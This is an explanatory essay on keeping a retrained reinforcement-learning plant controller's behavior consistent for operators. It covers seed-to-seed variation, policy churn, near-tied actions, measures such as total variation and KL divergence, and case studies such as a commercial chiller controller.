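# Keeping a learned controller's behavior consistent across retraining and updates

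## What changes for operators when a plant controller is retrained

A learned controller is software that runs equipment using a rule found by machine learning rather than logic written by an engineer. Its owners can retrain it when new data arrive or someone finds a better method. The retrained controller may match or beat the old one on the quantity that training optimizes, such as energy saved, and still respond differently to the same weather, load or fault. Operators then still expect the old controller's behavior. Researchers have studied this variation mostly in classifiers, games and simulated robots, and hardly at all in working plants.

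### Control layers

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller computes a correction from the measurement and a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the correction. A chiller, the machine that cools water for a large building's air conditioning, has a loop that holds its outgoing water at, say, 44°F.

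Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, divides plant control into layers by speed. A regulatory layer holds variables at their setpoints from moment to moment, a supervisory layer above it chooses many of those setpoints, and an optimization layer, where one exists, works out which targets make economic sense. Each layer's output is a target for the layer below. Skogestad says that industrial plants usually have no optimization layer and that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer by hand.

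Operators use screens that show the current state of the process and its history, and that let them change setpoints and controller parameters. They are also the fallback when automation fails. NIST advises designing plants that can step down from full automation to a mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation.

The best-documented learned controller of this kind ran the chiller plants of two real facilities, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports that the controller saved about 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites compared with the rule-based supervisory controller it replaced. Every five minutes the software read 50 measurements and produced 12 settings, including water temperatures, a pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run.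 An operator had to flip a switch before the plant could use these settings. The plant automatically went back to the old rules if the software violated a limit by too much or found no permissible action. The developers or the building-management company could also turn the software off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

What an operator notices after retraining depends on where the learned component sits in the control stack. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes controllers that tune an existing loop, replace the loop, work with a model-based optimizer, or generate setpoints and schedules. If the learned component only generates setpoints, the targets change, but valves and compressors still track them exactly as before. If it replaces the loop, the plant's fastest reactions change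 too.

### What a training run produces

Engineers usually train such controllers with reinforcement learning, in which software improves a rule for acting by recording what followed from past actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a toy chemical process. The state is the current temperature and concentration. An action might be "high coolant flow", which has a 90% chance of lowering the temperature and a 10% chance of leaving it unchanged because of a disturbance. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions.

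After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For the chiller plants, the reward was the negative of the energy used in the last five minutes. The return is the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With good estimates of Q, control is mostly search. At each step, the chiller software scored up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and chose the one with the best predicted energy use. About 5% of the time it tried a different promising option to collect information, so even an unchanged version could act differently in the same conditions.

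A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, and it produces one policy. That policy depends partly on chance, because the neural network's initial weights and the order in which the run processes the data are random. A number called the random seed fixes both. Luo and colleagues' controller contained ten networks with the same architecture but different initial weights and data order, and it used disagreement among them to measure its own uncertainty. The designers expected identical training on identical data to give different answers in some states.

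### Three kinds of retraining

"Retraining" can mean running the same method on the same data with a new random seed. A plant has little reason to do this on purpose, but it is the cleanest case to study because any difference in the result comes from chance alone.

More often, retraining applies the same method to new data. The chiller software retrained every day on all the data collected so far, and each day added only about 300 samples. The reason to retrain is that plants change. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, names process models that drift over time as a significant risk. In reinforcement learning, the new data also come partly from the controller's own past actions, so each policy affects the data used to train the next one.

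Finally, developers may change the method or the architecture. Luo and colleagues did so after finding that the settings their network was supposed to choose had little effect on its output. They divided the network into separate parts with hand-picked inputs and stopped training on data from the old rule-based controller. To decide whether to deploy a new model, they mainly checked it against a few dozen known relationships, such as how much energy use should change when a chiller's setpoint moves by half a degree. This check is sensible, but it compares the new model with physics and plant history rather than with the previous model, so a model could pass and still run the plant in an unfamiliar way.

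There is little evidence on which of these changes operators would be told about. For processes with highly hazardous chemicals, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, calls for operating instructions that describe the logic of the control software, and for operators to learn of changes in procedure before they take effect. A US Environmental Protection Agency rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires written procedures for managing changes to technology and equipment but exempts "replacements in kind". On a plain reading, a new method that alters the operating instructions has to be announced. Retraining with a new seed or another day of data doesn't alter the written instructions, and a plant could argue that the result is a replacement in kind. Neither text mentions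 retraining, and most office buildings fall outside both. Luo and colleagues describe the daily retraining and the operator's switch in some detail, but they don't describe any step at which operators were told that the day's model differed from the previous one.

### What an operator knows about a controller

An operator who has worked with a controller for a year has a mental model of it, made up of mostly unwritten expectations about what it will do. These include the direction, size and timing of its responses. On a humid afternoon, for example, the operator might expect the cooling-tower setpoint to rise by two or three degrees within 15 minutes. The operator also expects the controller to need help in certain conditions, such as when a sensor is stuck or the load is near the plant's capacity.

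Engineers test for some of the same properties when they commission a loop. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes software agents for running a simulated chemical process, reports such a test on eight loops. Each setpoint moved five minutes into the run and moved back at 125 minutes, and the test checked whether the loop first went in the intended direction, settled within tolerance and returned to where it started. Operators acquire comparable knowledge slowly, by watching. They learn fastest about common conditions, which recur every day. A particular fault may occur only once a year, so knowing when to step in probably takes the longest to learn, and to relearn after an update. Training can fill some of the gap, and OSHA recommends simulated control panels on which operators practice recovering from upsets. However, a simulator that still runs the policy from before the update would teach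 operators to expect the old controller's behavior.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) brought this concern into machine learning in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors where users had learned to trust the old version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training did not produce compatible updates. How much incompatible updates hurt the people involved is a separate experimental question. This idea of compatibility only partly fits a plant controller, because several different setpoints may all be acceptable, whereas a classifier's answer is right or wrong. The definition covers when to trust a controller but largely leaves out the direction, size and timing of its actions.

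### Three senses of consistency

Two policies can be consistent in that they earn the same return, take the same action in the same state, or lead the plant through the same sequence of states over time. Showing that two policies are consistent in one of these senses doesn't always show that they are consistent in another.

A chiller gets rid of heat through a stream of condenser water, which a cooling tower then cools with fans and evaporation. Luo and colleagues found that the two machines trade off against each other: extra power spent in the tower makes the condenser water colder and lets the chiller use less. Take one humid afternoon and two policies, with invented numbers:

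| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Condenser-water setpoint | 70°F | 76°F |
| Tower fan power | 60 kW | 30 kW |
| Chiller power | 300 kW | 330 kW |
| Total power | 360 kW | 360 kW |

Both policies use 30 kWh every five minutes, so both earn a reward of −30. If their energy totals keep matching all summer, their returns will match too. But their actions differ by six degrees in the same state, and an operator used to hearing the fans work hard on such afternoons may suspect a tower fault. The chiller also runs closer to its limit under the new policy, so someone could have to intervene at a lower load. Range limits would not prevent any of this, since the chiller software allowed cooling-tower temperatures from 40°F to 100°F.

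Equal actions are a stronger requirement. If two policies gave the same action probabilities in every state, the plant would be equally likely to follow any given course under either policy, given the same starting point and weather. Agreement in *almost* every state guarantees much less. In Luo and colleagues' plants, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose two policies agree in all but one of the 288 five-minute steps of the old policy's day, differing only on whether to start a second chiller at one o'clock. From then until at least three o'clock, the plant would be in a different state under each policy, with different flows and temperatures on the operator's screen, even though the policies agreed on more than 99% of the states compared.

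Research outside plant control gives direct evidence that controllers with similar scores can behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot several times with the same algorithm, using ordinary training on a task where the method performs well. From the same starting position, a policy from one run began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

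Hussing and colleagues formally define consistency in terms of actions. They take two independent runs, measure how far apart their action probabilities are in a given state, and average over the states that trained policies visit. They add that this number means little without the return beside it, because an algorithm that always outputs the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent.

### Two measures of difference

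Two formulas are common for measuring how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. Suppose that in some state the old policy starts a second chiller with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, while the new policy starts it with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3

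The total variation distance between two policies runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never take the same action. It is fairly easy to interpret because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any action or group of actions.

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probability of each action, and averages it using the old policy's probabilities as weights:

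0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the policies gives about 0.31, so the direction matters, and Hussing and colleagues report a symmetric version for that or a similar reason. KL divergence is also far more sensitive than total variation distance to actions that one policy never takes. If the new policy always started the second chiller, its total variation distance from the old one would be only 0.1, but the KL divergence from old to new would be infinite, because the old policy sometimes waits and the new one never does.

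Neither formula was designed to reflect what a person perceives. If a controller always outputs the same setpoint in a given state, total variation distance can only be 0 or 1, so it is the same for a change from 70°F to 70.5°F as for a change from 70°F to 90°F.

### Four answers

A plant might keep a learned controller up to date without making its operators' experience worthless in one of four ways. It could retrain as often as needed and put the effort into helping operators adapt. It could change the controller rarely and review each change formally, as it would with new equipment. It could keep retraining but add a penalty during training for departing from what the old controller did. Or it could use training methods that arrive at the same policy, or nearly the same one, on every run.

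## How much policies differ between training runs, and why

For about a decade, researchers have measured how much the return varies between runs of the same training procedure, mainly because this variation makes it hard to tell whether a new algorithm beats an old one. They have measured variation in actions much less often, although operators see the actions rather than the return.

### Early evidence on scores

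Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, ten times with the same algorithm (TRPO) and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the training runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages differed enough to look like results from different algorithms (t-test, p = 0.0016).

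That p-value may be too low. All ten runs came from the same procedure, so a sound test should give a p-value that low for only about two in every thousand random splits. The test may have treated neighboring points on a learning curve as independent. Still, the experiment shows that five runs can be too few to establish an algorithm's average performance, and a plant deploys the policy from only one run. For another algorithm, DDPG, the 95% confidence interval for the average return on the same robot was 3,664 to 6,574.

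Results also depended on the code. With the same network size, three published implementations of TRPO produced average returns of about 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Switching software libraries may therefore change a controller more than changing the seed does.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) examined how well an average score describes a single trained policy. They trained agents on five Atari video games, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and had every policy play 100 games. In some combinations, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, and sampling only a few games per seed would have made them look different. In others, the average was misleading. On Q\*bert, policies trained with the A2C algorithm tended to score either high or low, giving a distribution with two peaks, and their average of about 2,425 was among their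 least common scores. Two other algorithms showed no double peak on Q\*bert, so the game probably didn't cause it. On Space Invaders, a double peak appeared only when the researchers pooled all the seeds, which suggests that policies from some seeds had learned a better way of playing than others.

### Evidence from 2026

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policies learned by imitation, copying recorded human demonstrations, so there was no reward or exploration. Every seed had the same data. With 50 demonstrations, four seeds of a policy called SmolVLA succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts.

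Some of that spread is measurement noise. Cowling also tested unchanged policies twice on the same ten ball positions. The two scores differed by two successes on average, and a third of the positions switched between success and failure. Cowling estimates that two scores on ten positions have to differ by about six successes before chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so 3 against 9 barely meets that threshold. The same noise would complicate any count of negative flips, the cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong.

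The stronger evidence that the seeds differed comes from how their attempts failed. SmolVLA's arm often never started moving, probably because the demonstrations opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the person began to move. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts, a spread that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.001). Once moving, they did about equally well. The pattern was less clear with 50 demonstrations, where one of the seeds that scored 3 did so despite starting nine times.

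Seeds of a second kind of policy, Diffusion Policy, differed in how they recovered from mistakes. When trained on 100 demonstrations, both seeds usually missed the ball at the first grasp, but one went on to reach it in 7 of 10 attempts and the other in 2 of 20. Across all four kinds of policy, seeds hardly differed in how accurately they aimed the first grasp. Cowling found no clear seed differences in success for the remaining two kinds, though ten attempts per seed are too few to detect small differences.

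I expect starting and recovering to matter a lot to anyone supervising such a machine, because they determine when a person has to step in.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested how much a policy's decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. The policy was a language model that follows a group conversation, writes out some reasoning, and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained it by reinforcement learning with three seeds, rewarding only correct decisions. They then compared how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and when they replaced it with neutral filler text. The filler changed more decisions than the cut in two runs, by 4.6 and 11.0 percentage points, and fewer in the third, by 7.0 points. Each difference was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with only one run could have drawn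 a confident conclusion in either direction. The task is very different from plant control, but identical training still produced opposite results on a behavioral test.

Other results from 2026 look more reassuring, at least on average. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small for simulated agents that learned from recorded data to reach goals. The average variances correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate. In *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), a controller draws a bow across a modeled string. Five seeds, each averaged over the same ten starting conditions, had a spread of only 1.3 points, compared with 19.4 points between the starting conditions. However, in a test of twenty seeds, the standard deviation between seeds on a single test condition was typically about 10 points. This larger figure is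 closer to what operators experience, because they meet conditions one at a time.

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the seed if nothing else changes. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced policies with identical weights, while runs with different seeds varied in return by about 7%. Fixing the seed is useful for auditing a controller, but it doesn't help much with retraining on new data, because the same seed then no longer guarantees the same policy.

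### Policy churn

What happens within a single run partly explains why policies differ between runs. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose network estimates the value Q(s, a) of every available action. The agent's greedy action is the one with the highest estimate. Training takes millions of small steps. In each step, the software draws a batch of recorded experience (32 moments of play for one of the agents) and adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates fit that batch better.

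Schaul and colleagues compared an agent's greedy actions immediately before and after a single learning step, across states it had recently encountered. They measured the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over those states. For greedy policies, this is the fraction of states in which the preferred action changed. They called this kind of rapid change, much of which may be unnecessary, "policy churn".

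In a typical run on Atari games, one learning step changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. The two agents tested averaged about 9% and 6%, despite having different networks, batch sizes and training methods. At the higher rate, a run of ten million steps changes the preferred action in the average state about a million times. In Pong, each step still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving, so most of those late changes can't have improved the policy.

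Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many learning steps it takes for the preferred action to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

Training on a batch of 32 moments can affect many states because the network uses the same weights for every state. Adjusting the weights to fit one state also shifts the estimates in others. When two actions have close estimates, a small shift can change which one ranks higher.

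Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes by changing one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the distribution of training data fixed, and when they trained the network on observed returns instead of its own changing estimates. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. Churn also fell substantially with an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of all actions except the best one, which widens the gap between the best and second-best actions. Duplicate actions, such as two buttons with the same effect, did not explain the churn.

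The proposed explanation is that high churn needs both a nonlinear network, in which any training step can affect every state, and a noisy learning process. This fits the experiments well, although most of them used games with at most 18 possible actions. In a preliminary test, a network learning to classify handwritten digits did not show high churn. It changed its label for the average image about ten times over the whole of training. Results on the stability of classifiers may therefore understate the problem for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

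### Near-ties between actions

When two actions have close estimates, training runs can disagree about which is better, with little effect on the return. Suppose one condenser-water setpoint uses 360 kW in total and another uses 361 kW. Each training run estimates both values, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 kW, and picks the setpoint with the lower estimate.

The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 kW. A run picks the worse setpoint if this error is more than 1 kW in the wrong direction, which has probability Φ(−1/2.83) ≈ 0.36, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them picks the worse setpoint:

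2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.46

The average cost of these mistakes is 0.36 × 1 kW, or about 0.4 kW per run. Other gaps give the following results:

| True difference in cost | A run picks the worse setpoint | Two runs disagree | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 36% | 46% | 0.36 kW |
| 2 kW | 24% | 36% | 0.48 kW |
| 5 kW | 4% | 7% | 0.19 kW |
| 10 kW | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.002 kW |

With these errors, the average power wasted never exceeds about 0.5 kW whatever the gap, because runs rarely choose the worse setpoint when the gap is large. Two controllers could therefore choose different setpoints almost half the time while their energy use differed by around 0.1%. An engineer who compared only their returns would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the setpoints could be several degrees apart.

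The 46% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real plant. More options make disagreement more likely. With ten equally good settings and independent errors, two runs would differ 90% of the time, and Luo and colleagues' chiller software scored up to 100,000 combinations. But runs that learn from the same data share some errors, which push them toward the same choice. Neighboring settings also tend to have similar errors, so some disagreements would amount to a fraction of a degree. Better estimates reduce disagreement, but slowly. Averaging ten networks with independent errors would cut the error from 2 kW to about 0.6 kW, yet two such averages would still disagree 23% of the time when the gap between two settings is 1 kW.

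Schaul and colleagues define a policy's null space as the set of all policies that have the same value as that policy in every state. The null space is large when some actions have no effect or when several routes lead to the same outcome. Training can then keep changing the policy within this space indefinitely without any loss of return, as apparently happened in Pong.

### When training stops

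If preferred actions keep changing after the return has leveled off, the deployed controller's behavior depends partly on when training stops. At the rate measured in Pong, one more learning step would change the preferred action in about one state in twenty. Ten more steps could change it in up to half of states, though probably fewer because some changes reverse earlier ones. An operator could therefore notice a difference between controllers trained for 10,000,000 and 10,000,010 steps, even though engineers have no reason to prefer either number.

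A policy's return can also depend on when training stops. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained policies on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, using PPO, a common algorithm. Returns rose and fell during training, more on some tasks than others. On a two-legged walking task, the current policy's return was typically below the best so far by 44% of the gap between the best and average returns so far. On a lunar-landing task, the figure was 2%. Choosing among saved policies by running separate test episodes gave a better policy than keeping the last one in about two-thirds of comparisons. This is a sensible way to protect the return, but when policies have nearly equal scores, which one gets chosen is left to chance.

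### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, developed a method called CHAIN that reduces churn directly. They argue that churn feeds on itself: unintended changes in the value estimates alter the policy, unintended changes in the policy alter the value estimates, and both distort the next learning step. CHAIN draws a second batch of recorded states at each step and penalizes the network for changing its outputs there. For value estimates, training minimizes

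ordinary loss on the first batch + λ × average of (Q_now(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a))² on the second batch

where Q_previous comes from the network one step earlier and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term for policies uses either the squared difference between actions or the KL divergence between action probabilities.

Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with six algorithms on 20 simulated tasks and eight recorded datasets. They also found churn in algorithms that output continuous actions, which are more like setpoints than discrete actions are. CHAIN reduced the churn and often raised the return. The gains were large for some big networks, which churn more. With a network four times the usual width, the average return of a simulated four-legged robot rose from about 3,014 to 4,917. Other gains were small, and on one maze dataset the score was slightly lower with the policy penalty,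 though within the margin of error.

It is less clear that CHAIN makes separate runs more alike. On one simulated hand-manipulation task, the standard error of the score across seeds was 13.5 without CHAIN and 2.0 with it. But the scores without CHAIN appear to come from a published benchmark, so the two spreads may not be comparable. Even if they are, similar scores don't imply similar actions. The penalty ties a network only to its own recent past, so I expect that the exact stopping point will matter less but that two runs could still end up with different policies.

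Some churn may also be worth keeping. A learning agent has to try different actions to discover which work, so engineers usually add occasional random actions. Schaul and colleagues found that on many Atari games they could remove the random actions after the earliest phase of training and still get good performance, because churn supplied enough variety. Performance sometimes fell when they instead reduced churn in the agent's play by having an older copy of the network choose the actions, and it often collapsed when they removed both sources of variety.

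This is a reason to keep some churn, but not as much as ordinary training produces. In the same study, refreshing the acting copy only about once every 1,000 steps kept most of the benefit. Tang and Berseth's higher returns also suggest that much of the churn is unhelpful. Moreover, churn helps only while a controller is still learning. Once engineers freeze and deploy a policy, it keeps whichever actions the last training step happened to favor.

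### Buildings, water networks and chemical processes

Few studies of buildings, water networks or chemical plants seem to compare the actions of policies trained from different seeds, and the usual reporting standards don't require it. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review of methods for controlling physical systems such as fluid flows, describes the standard practice as training 5 to 20 seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation of performance. Those figures wouldn't show whether two policies with equal returns act in opposite ways.

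Recent work on plant-like problems mostly reports how well learned policies perform, without comparing how they behave. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated test problems, includes a water network in which a learned controller decides every hour which of two pumps to run. For that task, it reports average returns with confidence intervals over six seeds. It does plot the policies learned with three different seeds, but for a financial trading task. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) trains agents on a simulated chemical batch process, using 96 combinations of settings in each of three scenarios. It reports that almost all of the agents reached a good or at least reasonable policy. It judges them by learning curves and average batch time, which can't show how differently those policies would run the process.

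*Learning in the Tropics* (2026) studies policies that schedule jobs by weighting a short list of factors, such as due date and remaining work. It reports how much both the cost and the learned weights varied across five seeds, so a reader can check whether the runs learned the same priorities. The standard deviation of the cost ranged from about 2.5% of the mean on small problems to 15% on one of the largest. A deep network's weights can't be read this way, so its developers would have to compare the actions chosen by policies from different runs.

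*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compares the actions of controllers that adjust room temperature to keep occupants comfortable. A controller based on a deep network achieved about the same comfort as a simpler one that used Q-learning, but it made larger and more frequent temperature changes. Occupants and building staff could well notice that difference, which would not appear in a comfort score alone. However, the paper compares training methods, so it doesn't show how much two runs of the same method with different random seeds would differ.

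Plant engineers could fill much of this gap without touching any equipment. They could train five policies on the same data with different random seeds, compute each policy's setpoints for a month of logged conditions, and record the differences in degrees and kilowatts. To see how those differences would build up over a day of operation, they would need a simulator or a trial on the plant.

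## The case for retraining often and helping operators adapt

Plants change, so a controller that learned how the equipment behaved last year can be wrong about it this year. This is the main argument against training a controller once and never replacing it, even though doing so would avoid differences between training runs. Official guidance also favors keeping models up to date. On this view, the owner should retrain as often as new data justify it, tell the operators what changed, and help them adjust.

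### Drift in working plants

Luo and colleagues ran into several kinds of drift with their cooling controller. Scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and lower its efficiency, which jumps when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift out of calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Engineers also changed the software that passed the controller's settings to the equipment several times during the live tests.

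The controller had learned to work around a sensor error. The water supplied to the building had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. The sensor that a chiller used to hold its setpoint read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water at 43°F, colder than necessary. The controller learned to choose 47°F instead. If a technician then made the two sensors agree, a frozen controller might keep choosing 47°F, and the water would be 2°F over the limit.

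In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), many of whom also worked on the cooling controller, warn that policies trained on one live system for a limited time are not robust to different equipment conditions or weather.

None of this measures how much a frozen controller would lose. Luo and colleagues did not test one because their tests were too short for two versions to each run under similar conditions. Savings at one site grew during the test, but of the three possible reasons the researchers suggest, only one involves retraining, which is that the model had more data. The other two are that engineers fixed software faults and that autumn weather left more room to save energy.

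Some evidence for frequent retraining comes from outside plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send a notification. Its first version learned entirely from records of the system it replaced and performed about as well as that system. It then improved as daily retraining added the results of its own decisions. This gain comes from learning from its own actions rather than from following drift, and it should be largest early on.

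A rough calculation suggests that the benefit of each added day of data fades quickly. If a model's error falls with the square root of the amount of data, as it does for a simple average, the eighth day of data cuts the error by about 6% and the ninety-first by about half a percent. Frequent retraining is therefore most useful at the start, when a facility manager expects the learned controller to match the old rules within a few weeks, according to Luo and colleagues. After a few months, the main reason to retrain daily is drift.

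A model retrained every day on all the data so far can also adapt slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the sensor in the earlier example was recalibrated after 90 days of operation. Ten days later, a model that learned only the average offset in its data would still predict an offset of 1.8°F (2 × 90/100), when the true offset was zero. A neural network given both sensors' current readings could do much better. Still, an owner who retrains to keep up with changes in a plant has to decide how fast to discard old data as well as how often to retrain.

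### The live tests

The best evidence for a frequently retrained controller is the pair of live tests, each about three months long. The learned controller and the conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both would operate under similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the plant. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within the same band, and weighted each band by the time the plant spent in it.

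The savings of 9% and 13% were measured against better rules than most plants have, because engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the tests. The learned controller did best in cool weather and at low load. At high temperatures and loads, the equipment ran close to its maximum capacity, which left the controller fewer options, so savings over a long hot summer could be smaller.

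These results show that a controller retrained daily can beat a good set of fixed rules, but they don't show that it needed daily retraining to do so. A newly trained model that predicts better also won't necessarily save more energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of predictive models to the energy that facilities actually save.

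The alternating design would have made it hard to learn much about operators. Control switched every day between two quite different systems, so anyone watching would have struggled to notice a smaller difference between Monday's learned model and Wednesday's.

### How predictable the cooling controller was

The controller chose the best of up to 100,000 candidates, so near-ties were likely, and each retraining could change its response by breaking them differently. This effect would be larger if each day's ten networks started from new random weights than if they continued from the previous day's weights.

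The controller's caution also changed as it learned. It rejected a combination of settings if the predicted value of a limited quantity, plus one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions, exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit on supply water is 45°F and the networks predict 44.4°F on average for some combination. If their standard deviation is 1°F, the total is 45.4°F and the controller rejects the combination. A month later, more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.4°F, and the total of 44.8°F passes. An operator could then see the plant run in a way it never had before, even though the equipment and weather were normal. This is an intended effect of learning, so making training runs more repeatable would not remove it.

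Other features made the controller steadier from one decision to the next. Most candidates were close to the current settings, and none moved a continuous setpoint by more than a maximum step. This prevented the largest jumps, although a series of small steps could still take the plant into an unfamiliar state within an hour or two. The controller's occasional experiments made it less steady. Chervonyi and colleagues note that developers have to negotiate such experiments with the facility's staff, who often want the controller to settle early on the best actions it has found.

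Luo and colleagues used fixed rules, based on engineering knowledge and historical data, to decide how many chillers to run. Daily retraining therefore could not change how many would run in a given state. This decision is one of the most visible in the plant, because a large machine starts or stops, and it affects energy use. In one band of mild weather, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW) and less at 800 tons.

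They did this to make learning easier, not to help operators. Because of the two-hour limit on switching chillers, the decision required looking two hours ahead, while the model behind the other settings looked only 15 minutes ahead. They also did not let the controller set the order in which the chillers took turns, because its effects last for weeks. But the same approach is useful for any plant that retrains often, which can keep the decisions operators notice most under fixed rules and let retraining change the rest. The plant gives up whatever energy a learned decision would have saved, which the tests did not measure.

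Operators could also learn the controller's constraints instead of its usual behavior. The controller worked under 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and retraining doesn't alter them. An operator who knows the action constraints can rule out many settings on the first day of a new model. In practice, though, the developers worked with Trane, which provided the building-management system, to relax the constraints after the controller did not behave as they expected under the original ones. At times the original constraints conflicted and left no permissible action, and several times they ruled out actions taken under the old rules.

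Luo and colleagues found some of these problems by regularly comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rules. However, they report no measure of how much the chosen settings changed from one day's model to the next, or of what the facility managers expected the controller to do. They defined the objective as energy use over a fixed period, without discounting future use, partly because managers would find that easier to understand.

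### More recent retraining schedules

Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robots and language models, and that few are adequately documented. The retraining schedules that developers have published range from daily to about every six weeks.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent system closest to plant control, a hotel controller that sets the positions of chilled-water valves. It retrains at 02:00 every night on a mixture of the day's records and older ones. A penalty during training keeps its actions close to those of the deployed version. Software then scores the new version on data from Sundays excluded from training, and an approved version replaces the old one between two decisions. The developers had trained an earlier controller once and frozen it, and its inability to adapt was one of five reasons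 they retired it. Its replacement has not yet controlled any valves; it runs in "shadow" on 104 units, which means that the software logs its recommendations but doesn't carry them out.

Ali and colleagues measure behavior directly. They calculate the median and 90th-percentile gap between the valve positions chosen by the learned controller and the existing one, and the share of positions that are within ten percentage points of each other. When the two differ by at least five points, they count how often the learned controller departs in the physically right direction. Operators could get a short daily summary of how much the controller had changed if the same figures were computed against the previous night's version.

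Stock replenishment is further from plant control but in much wider use. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports full deployment of a learned policy on Alibaba's shopping platform Tmall. According to Rawat, Alibaba retrains it about every six weeks on the most recent 90 days of data, so nearly half of the data are new each time. After three months, a new day would be only about 1% of the cooling controller's data. The stock policy is updated less often, but each update could change its behavior more because a larger share of the data is new.

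The way the stock policy sets orders should make those changes easier to follow. Its network produces a target for total stock, and the order is the target minus the stock already on hand or on its way, with a minimum of zero. If the target is 500 units and 420 are on hand or on the way, the policy orders 80. After retraining, a planner can see which targets changed instead of comparing orders, which also depend on the day's stock. A plant controller that similarly set daily or hourly targets would be easier to explain than one that searched through combinations of 12 settings.

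The Facebook system also limited visible change with an automatic controller, which adjusted the threshold for sending so that the share of notifications sent stayed close to the previous system's. Retraining could change individual decisions while the overall volume stayed about the same.

### Showing operators what changed

Release notes work well for intended changes, such as a new limit or an extra sensor. But daily retraining mostly produces unintended changes, which someone has to find before documenting them.

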